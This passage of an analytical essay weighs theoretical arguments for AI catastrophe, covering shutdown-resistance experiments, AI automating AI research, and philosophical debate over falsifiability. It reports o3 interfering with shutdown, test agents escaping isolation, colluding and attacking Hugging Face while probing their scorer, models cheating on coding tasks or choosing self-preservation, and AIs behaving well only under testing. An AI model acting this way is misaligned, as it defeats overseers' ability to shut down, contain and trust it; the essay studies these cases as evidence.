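Researchers can now test both claims on capable AI systems, which nobody could do in 2014. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave the AI model o3 simple maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown program to keep working. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

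This looks very much like Omohundro's chess robot. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the model was simply confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they rewrote the prompt to make clear that the shutdown came first, the interference disappeared. Their result suggests that o3 was trying to complete its task and had no separate wish to survive. Omohundro's argument doesn't require such a wish, because his robot resists shutdown only in order to play chess. The argument does imply, however, that the resistance should be hard to remove, and in this case a clearer instruction removed it.

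In a much more serious case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

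These motives have at least three possible explanations. On Omohundro's theory, information about the scorer and access to other machines are useful to almost any agent that needs a high score, so a capable agent will tend to seek them. A second explanation is habit. If looking for the scorer sometimes led to higher reward during reinforcement learning, the agents may have learned to do it without working out that it would be useful. The third explanation is that OpenAI had given them hacking tasks, and they used the skill it was testing on a target it had not authorised.

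These readings lead to different expectations. If the agents worked out that access and information would be useful, similar behaviour should turn up in tasks that involve neither hacking nor a score. If the behaviour came from training on scored tasks, developers may be able to reduce it by changing what they reward. If the third reading is right, agents doing ordinary office work should rarely do anything like this. The readings can also be true together, and it is hard to choose between them from the agents' written reasoning, which may not be what determined their actions.

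The incident strongly supports the weak claim. A program broke into other people's machines when nobody had asked it to, which sounded like science fiction in 2008. The incident is less clear evidence for the strong claim. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, though some of them may have had no opportunity. Many people also use similar models every day, and most of that work involves no attempt to seize resources or avoid shutdown. A defender of the strong claim could reply that today's models are usually too weak, or too closely supervised, to gain anything by trying. If so, the strong claim is a forecast about future systems, and current ones can do little to confirm or refute it.

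### Is AI now improving AI?

Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's basement scenario both depend on recursive self-improvement, and AI companies have begun to measure the share of their research that AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

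OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. They also had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

Figures like these can suggest a larger speedup than AI provides. Suppose researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and AI does four-fifths of that instantly. They still need 68 per cent of the original time, so the work goes about one and a half times as fast, even though AI writes most of the code. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved greatly since then, but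 the result is a good reason to be wary of companies' estimates of their own progress.

AI can help with research without causing an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to lead to further improvements at least as large. Suppose an advance makes AI research better by 10 units and leads to another advance k times as large, which leads to another k times as large as that, and so on. If k is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20. If k is 1.1, the gains keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that the feedback from AI to AI research is real but not yet self-sustaining, which in this simple model means that k is still below 1. Progress therefore still depends on people and on more computing power.

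This finding is compatible with Good's argument, because he was writing about a machine that surpasses people at everything. It fits Hanson's expectations better than the basement story, since AI's share of the work has grown over many months in large companies that publish figures on it. But Yudkowsky did not expect the process to look dramatic from the start. In 2008 he compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Almost nothing happened while each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly less than one other to split. Once the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If AI research works in a similar way, slow growth while k is below 1 is little evidence of how fast growth would be once k exceeds 1.

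## Do these failures weaken today's theoretical arguments for catastrophe?

People have repeatedly used theories of intelligence to predict what machines would do, and been wrong. These failures are a good reason to doubt theoretical arguments that catastrophe is nearly certain, because an abstract argument can be valid without describing the machines people end up building. They are a much weaker reason to think the danger is small, because many of the failed predictions were claims that machines could not do something, and people rely on similar claims when they argue that AI is safe.

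### The pessimistic induction

The philosopher Larry Laudan gave the best-known argument from past failures in "A Confutation of Convergent Realism" (1981). He listed scientific theories that were successful but turned out to be false. For example, physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric and light as a wave in a substance called the ether. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory we still think describes real things, one could find half a dozen we now think do not. He wanted to show that success is poor evidence of truth. Philosophers have since turned his list into a pessimistic induction, the inference that current theories are probably false because most comparable past theories were.

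Someone could apply the same reasoning to AI risk:

1. People have derived many confident forecasts about machines from theories of intelligence.
2. Most of these forecasts were wrong.
3. Abstract-model risk arguments, which infer catastrophe from general properties of capable goal-pursuing systems, produce a confident forecast in the same way.
4. So this forecast is probably wrong too.

In one way this induction is stronger than Laudan's. The theories on his list had successes. Laplace, for example, used the caloric theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound. If theories that successful turned out to be false, a theory with few successful predictions deserves even less trust.

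The famous failures are not a fair sample of forecasts, so they give less support than they seem to for the claim that most forecasts were wrong. A flaw in one argument for catastrophe also does not show that catastrophe will not happen, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

### What can survive when a theory fails

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall replied to Laudan that scientists often keep an important part of a theory they reject. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel, who thought of light as a vibration of the ether, worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. For light that hits a surface head-on, the reflected share is

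((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

where n is the material's refractive index, a measure of how much it slows light. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, which gives 4 per cent. Physicists later gave up the ether and explained light as an electromagnetic wave, but the new theory leads to the same formula. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is and right about the mathematical structure of its behaviour.

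Defenders of the risk arguments can similarly say that although Yudkowsky was wrong about who would build advanced AI and how, his argument about what a very capable goal-pursuing machine would do does not depend on those details. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would have the same reasons to avoid being turned off whether its program were a neural network or a set of hand-written rules.

However, Fresnel's formula had agreed with careful measurements, so physicists had good reason to expect any better theory to preserve it. The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that people who use Worrall's defence tend to identify the essential part of a theory only after they know which part survived. The same objection applies to anyone who decides that the essential part was always the one nobody can test yet, after the forecasts about basement projects and early deadlines have failed. To justify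 the same trust as Fresnel's formula, that part would need successful predictions of its own, and the evidence so far on AI systems' drives is mixed.

### Choosing the reference class

An induction also depends on which past cases count as comparable, and the argument for catastrophe belongs to several classes at once.

| Class of past cases | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Forecasts derived from theories of intelligence | Distrust the argument for catastrophe |
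| Claims that machines could not do something | Distrust assurances that AI will stay too weak to be dangerous |
| Warnings of worldwide disaster | Distrust the warning |
| Dangers that people played down | Take the warning seriously |

The last two classes appear in a dispute about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They point out that people have often ignored catastrophic risks, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. Shariatmadari (2025) answers in his review of the book that many predicted catastrophes never happened, and cites Malthus's prediction about population, the Y2K bug and Yudkowsky's own forecast about nanotechnology. But he adds that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom and still be right, and that we have every incentive to disbelieve arguments like these.

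Neither list of examples gives us a probability, because each side chose cases that suited its point. Some cases are also hard to classify. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before 2000, so the lack of a disaster does not show that the warning was false. And nobody would be left to record a forecast of human extinction that came true, so people can only ever observe the ones that failed.

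In several of the clearest failures, such as Lucas's use of Gödel's theorem and Minsky and Papert's pessimism about larger networks, the mathematics was correct but the premise connecting it to real machines was wrong. Today's theoretical arguments for catastrophe could fail in the same way, because they assume that advanced AI will resemble the theory's abstract agent closely enough for the theory's conclusions to apply.

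### A correct argument about the wrong subject

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this premise in a long written conversation in 2021. Ngo began with Yudkowsky's early work on recursive self-improvement, which he thought relied too much on a powerful abstraction and paid too little attention to how such abstractions become "messier" in the real world. In particular, Ngo expected AI to make substantial progress before it began rapidly improving itself. He suspected that Yudkowsky was now making a similar mistake about consequentialism, which in this debate means choosing actions for their expected outcomes.

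Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a foreseeable mistake but described it differently. He argued that we learn little from saying that the world is messy unless we can predict which way the mess will push events. He compared his mistake to that of a company that worries about how to serve a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app. The company's ideas about serving a million users may have been good, even though it failed for another reason.

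Yudkowsky said he had similarly concentrated on recursive self-improvement because it was an interesting way for AI to advance and his strongest answer to Hanson. He had overlooked the duller possibility that developers could get powerful AI by running existing methods on thousands of specialised chips. He still thought his argument was right about self-improvement, but "other things were also true" and happened first.

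A calculation can be correct but wrong as a forecast. In the 1890s, someone could have correctly calculated that a city with ten times as many horses would have ten times as much manure in its streets. This would have been badly wrong as a forecast for 1950, because people replaced horses with cars.

Ngo replied that a forecast includes an unstated premise, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. If that premise is false, a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect argument about the future. Yudkowsky accepted this ("Sure") and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud. Ngo then made three claims:

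1. The argument from consequentialism to human extinction needs this premise.
2. A surprising revolution in AI would make the premise harder to believe, even if we could not say in advance what the revolution would be.
3. If someone had told us in 2008 that such a revolution was coming, we should have become less confident that recursive self-improvement was the key to understanding advanced AI and its risks.

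Yudkowsky replied that he had already allowed for surprises by saying that people should prepare for a "miracle", an unexpected development that makes survival possible. He saw no reason to expect the surprise to concern consequentialism in particular. He compared expecting a specific revolution with specific benefits to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball drawn was 37. When Ngo asked how likely it was that a miracle would save humanity, Yudkowsky said less than 10 per cent, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

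He also thought that Ngo had misread the original argument. He said he had offered recursive self-improvement as a way for an already very capable AI to go much further, not as the way AI would first reach human level. On this reading, deep learning did not refute his central claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI outside human control would improve itself very quickly. That claim is still untested. But his expectation that a small team could start the process with a clever program did concern how AI would become capable, and that expectation has fared badly.

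Ngo had the stronger argument about what a forecast requires. Yudkowsky's distinction matters for deciding what to learn from the error, but people who planned around his forecast would have been equally unprepared however the error was described. Yudkowsky was right, however, that surprises don't necessarily make the world safer. A surprise weakens the case for the forecaster's model, but its effect on the risk depends on what the surprise is. The success of deep learning, for example, brought capable AI sooner than many people expected, which left less time to study how to control it.

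An estimate close to 100 per cent can barely rise. If someone who is 99 per cent sure of catastrophe begins to doubt their model, and other reasonable models give lower figures, their estimate has to fall. The same doubt would raise the estimate of someone who had been 99 per cent sure of safety.

### Is the theory definite enough to predict anything?

Much of the rest of the conversation concerned expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs how good each outcome would be by how likely it is. Yudkowsky thinks that any system capable of solving many new problems will work at least roughly like this. Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with the theory. He did not mean that it should already have predicted a catastrophe, but he found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for machines nobody has built had led to so few new insights about things we can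 check now.

Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions come true all the time, but people overlook them because they seem like common sense. People want some things more than others, and they prefer actions they think will get them what they want. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, the theory implies they will look for another. He compared this with the evolutionary prediction that humans will enjoy sex. Nobody is impressed by that prediction because everyone already knew the fact, but without evolution there would be no particular reason to expect it.

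He also pointed out that we have only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He argued that anyone who refuses to draw conclusions from them will end up relying on other theories without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so little data made successful predictions more important. He said people often find a beautiful theory that fits what they already know, then greatly overestimate how well the facts support it. Testing predictions made in advance is science's most reliable protection against this.

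In the discussion that followed, Ngo questioned whether expected utility was a precise concept, which he considered a more basic issue than whether the theory was true. The term has an exact meaning in a simple gamble with known prizes and probabilities, but he suspected that outside such cases it might be more like a suggestive metaphor. People say that money "flows" and markets are "turbulent", for example, but the physics of fluids is not a theory of the economy. Ngo wanted advance predictions because they would help him tell whether Yudkowsky had more than a metaphor.

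Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He argued that nobody asked Newton to prove that calculus was powerful mathematics before he used it to describe the planets, though they could ask how he knew the planets moved as his equations described. The equivalent question for expected utility, he said, is how we know that a real system comes close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that it is clear what each symbol in calculus stands for, but he could not tell how to apply Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism to a new case.

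One participant tried to meet the demand with an example from biology. Many bacteria can turn chemical A into chemical B and B back into A. If running the cycle wastes energy, expected utility theory implies that a cell should not run both processes at once. If biologists found a cell that did, a defender of the theory would expect the apparent waste to have an unnoticed purpose. The participant accepted that failing to find one after a careful search would count heavily against the theory. Like the proposal of an eighth planet, this repair gives other people something to check. But a success with bacteria would be only indirect evidence about neural networks, because training is very different from natural selection.

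Both men therefore accept that the mathematics can be sound even when its application is in doubt. Yudkowsky is right that no experiment can refute a theorem about consistent preferences. But predicting catastrophe also requires evidence that trained networks will have stable, harmful preferences and will pursue them across very different situations. As Armstrong and colleagues observed about Omohundro's argument, it is not enough to say that an AI will maximise utility.

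### Are end points easier to predict than paths?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained with anything like current methods would have goals its developers did not choose, and that if it became far more capable than people, it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. They do not claim to know when or how this would happen. To explain how they can still be confident about the outcome, they distinguish hard calls from easy calls. In their lottery example, it is hard to predict which numbers will come up, but easy to predict that a particular ticket will almost certainly lose. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, opens with the same distinction. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the lottery example and considers the passage one of the book's strong ones.

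We can often predict an outcome without predicting the details. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of surviving each minute. We cannot say when it will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is ½ to the 60th power, or less than one in a billion billion. Similarly, a beginner who plays a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

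The history of AI also gives this defence some support. Simon was wrong about the date and the method when he predicted a computer chess champion, but a computer did become champion. Researchers achieved several aims of the Dartmouth proposal using methods that most of its authors would not have expected. Forecasts that a machine will eventually do some task have an important advantage because researchers can try many approaches and only one has to work.

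But each easy call depends on knowing something that holds in nearly every way events could unfold. We know the odds for every lottery ticket and the decay rate of the atom. In chess, the rules are fixed, one player's win is the other's loss, and the program has already beaten thousands of people. We have no comparable knowledge about people and superhuman AI. It is not clear that people and AIs would be opponents, that all the AIs would be on one side, or that an AI's "winning" would mean everyone dies rather than just that it controls more resources than we do.

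Whether the outcome is predictable therefore depends partly on the events that lead to it. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI's goals with ours, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The answer to the third could change the answers to the other two. If smaller disasters come first, governments might restrict AI, or developers might learn how to prevent larger ones. If AI helps researchers understand neural networks before it becomes dangerous, alignment may be easier.

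Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that such efforts would have to succeed with every superhuman AI that anyone builds, while a single failure could be enough to cause catastrophe. This asymmetry is real and resembles the advantage that Simon's chess forecast had. It supports high confidence only if the chance of failure is substantial each time and one failure cannot be contained, and both conditions are disputed.

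Someone who knows how a process ends can usually predict something about its middle too. An astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. A radioactive atom is an exception, because it gives no sign that it is about to decay. If AI is like the asteroid, a theory that predicts catastrophe should also help us predict what weaker systems will do. If AI is like the atom, weaker systems may give no warning, and forecasters would need other evidence as good as our measurements of half-lives.

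### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the lack of such evidence their main objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence, but argue that a prediction is credible only if it follows from a theory that has evidence behind it. They consider a theory with no testable consequences for earlier systems to be in effect unfalsifiable. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or predict how easy they would be to make friendly, and have always said afterwards that their theory was compatible with what happened.

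The book's online appendix offers six kinds of evidence that AIs have "alien drives". For example, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in an invented scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all this behaviour is human. They note that Hitler was a real person, that people cheat and blackmail one another, and that most conversations with chatbots involve no such behaviour.

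S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong, replied to the essay point by point. S.K. argues that some AI behaviour really is alien, such as the spiral-obsessed persona that GPT-4o adopted with some users. S.K. also doubts that human drives in an AI would be reassuring, given what people did in Nazi Germany. The second point is stronger, because the argument for catastrophe requires AI to have harmful goals and great power, whether or not those goals resemble some people's. The dispute over the word "alien" does support the charge of vagueness, though, because neither side said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien.

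### How much does good behaviour prove?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues object that one could dismiss anyone's good behaviour like this. Someone who brings home-made biscuits to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is absurd. But billions of people have shared food, so we know that poisoners are very rare. We have no such experience with machines more capable than ourselves, so the comparison assumes much of what it is supposed to show.

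Friendly behaviour is still some evidence that an AI has good goals. Suppose an AI with harmful goals would behave well in a certain test 90 per cent of the time, because it has reason to hide them, and an AI with good goals would do so 99 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thinks the two are equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of harmful goals from 50 to about 48 per cent if the AI behaves well, and raise it to about 91 per cent if it behaves badly. Many independent good results would add up to stronger evidence, but millions of friendly conversations with one model are far from independent, because the same training produced them all.

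S.K. adds that no current model could take over the world or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. That may be correct, but if the theory leads us to expect good behaviour from weak systems, that behaviour cannot be evidence for the theory. And if defenders count bad behaviour in the theory's favour, they have to count its absence at least slightly against the theory. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident in a theory, thinks an experiment is equally likely to come out either way, and would become 60 per cent confident after one result. They must then be prepared to fall to 40 per cent after the other.

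Some people who share Yudkowsky's worry reply that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to another theory. If two people expect the same events until a machine surpasses us and disagree only about what happens next, neither can refute the other before then. A theory that can't be tested yet isn't thereby false, and the theory that everything will be fine has the same problem. They are right about this, so Barnett and colleagues cannot treat the lack of a test as evidence for safety. But the lack of a test does rule out extreme confidence, unless the forecaster has very strong grounds of another kind.

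The charge is also too broad when applied to Yudkowsky. He told Ngo that his views had shifted a lot in response to AlphaZero and deep learning. But he has not changed his claim that a superhuman AI built with current methods would almost certainly be fatal, which is the claim that most needs testing.

### Does training resemble evolution?

The book supports that claim with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, but it gave us a taste for ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Similarly, an AI may end up with goals very different from the ones its developers trained for. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a network directly, so they compare it to a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where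 everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

This is a serious objection to relying on the analogy, but finer control over the parameters does not determine how a network will behave in new situations. The training examples for Marcus's number-copying networks fitted two rules, and the networks did not learn the one he had in mind, even though training adjusted every parameter directly. Good behaviour in training may likewise fit both "do what people want" and "do what people will approve of when they check". Marcus's example shows that training can leave open which of two rules a network learns, but it does not support the claim that networks will almost always learn the harmful one. Large networks often do learn the rule their developers intended.

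The two sides also disagree about learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that the ideas must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the weak AIs and the strong ones. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but far from able to take over the world, and they argue that many AIs will also be somewhere in between. Developers have already made language models much more controllable by releasing them, observing problems and fixing them.

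Gradual progress would give people more chances to learn, but what they learn might not work on stronger systems. An AI that can recognise tests might behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. S.K. illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which developers improve their AIs step by step and almost fail to notice that one has turned against them. A story can show only that such a failure is conceivable, not that it is likely. Researchers can get some evidence by checking whether fixes that worked on one generation of models still work on the next.

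### Failed assurances

Past failures also weaken theoretical arguments for safety. One common argument is that language models lack some ingredient, such as understanding or a model of the physical world, and that no machine without it could threaten humanity. Critics have often used the same kind of reasoning to predict that language models would fail at a particular task, which the models then learned to do. Anyone who argues for safety this way needs to show that the ingredient is missing, that dangerous abilities require it, and that developers will not find a way to supply it.

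The record of failures therefore supports one part of the risk argument and casts doubt on another. The argument depends on machines becoming far more capable than people, and each mistaken claim about a limit on what machines can do makes that a little harder to rule out. It also depends on an abstract theory correctly describing what such machines would want and do, and the poor results of abstract theories are a reason to doubt this.

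The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has changed his mind partly because of Yudkowsky and Soares's foresight. In a blog post about their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that, having failed to see as far ahead as they did, the least he can do is update his views. That is reasonable, but their foresight about how much AI would matter is only indirect evidence for their claim that it will kill everyone.

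### A calculation

A simple model shows how doubts about the theory affect the total risk. Let a be the probability that the abstraction fits the superhuman systems people eventually build. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.95 if it fits and 0.05 if it does not. The total risk is then

0.95a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.9a

| Chance that the abstraction fits | Risk if it fits, weighted | Risk if it does not, weighted | Total risk |
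|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.035 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.14 |

On these figures, a little doubt about whether the abstraction fits is enough to rule out near-certainty of catastrophe, but even strong doubt leaves a substantial risk. Someone would have to be more than 94 per cent sure that the abstraction fits to be more than 90 per cent sure of catastrophe. Someone who thinks it has only a one in ten chance of fitting still faces a total risk of about one in seven.

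The model can also represent Ngo's claim about surprises. Suppose someone starts with a = 0.9 and thinks a revolution like deep learning was twice as likely if the abstraction does not fit than if it does. After one such surprise, a falls to 0.82 and the total risk to 0.79. After four independent ones, a would be 0.36 and the risk 0.37. Yudkowsky would probably reject the factor of two, since he thinks deep learning changed how people reached powerful AI but did not weaken his argument about powerful AI. If the surprise was equally likely whether or not the abstraction fits, a should not change.

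None of these inputs was measured, and some are questionable. Using 0.95 assumes that catastrophe is almost certain once the abstraction fits. If catastrophe instead required five further steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the risk would be 0.33, and the total for a = 0.9 would fall from 0.86 to 0.30.

The figure of 0.05 matters more when a is low. Using it partly assumes the conclusion that concern will survive, because the total can then never fall below 5 per cent, however little one trusts the theory. Someone who puts the risk from all other causes at 1 per cent, and the chance that the abstraction fits (a) at 3 per cent, gets a total of about 4 per cent, close to Garfinkel's estimate. Someone who worries about other routes to disaster, such as people gradually handing control to AIs whose goals are slightly wrong, might replace 0.05 with 0.3. The total for a = 0.1 would then be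 0.37, most of it unrelated to the abstract argument.

The abstraction may also fit an AI in some tasks but not others. An AI might pursue a goal consistently while it writes software and have no stable goals elsewhere. Developers will also build many systems, so the abstraction is more likely to fit at least one of them than to fit a typical one. If it had an independent 10 per cent chance of fitting each of ten systems, the chance that it fits at least one would be 65 per cent. The chances would not be independent, however, because developers use similar methods. One dangerous system among many safe ones might also be easier to contain.
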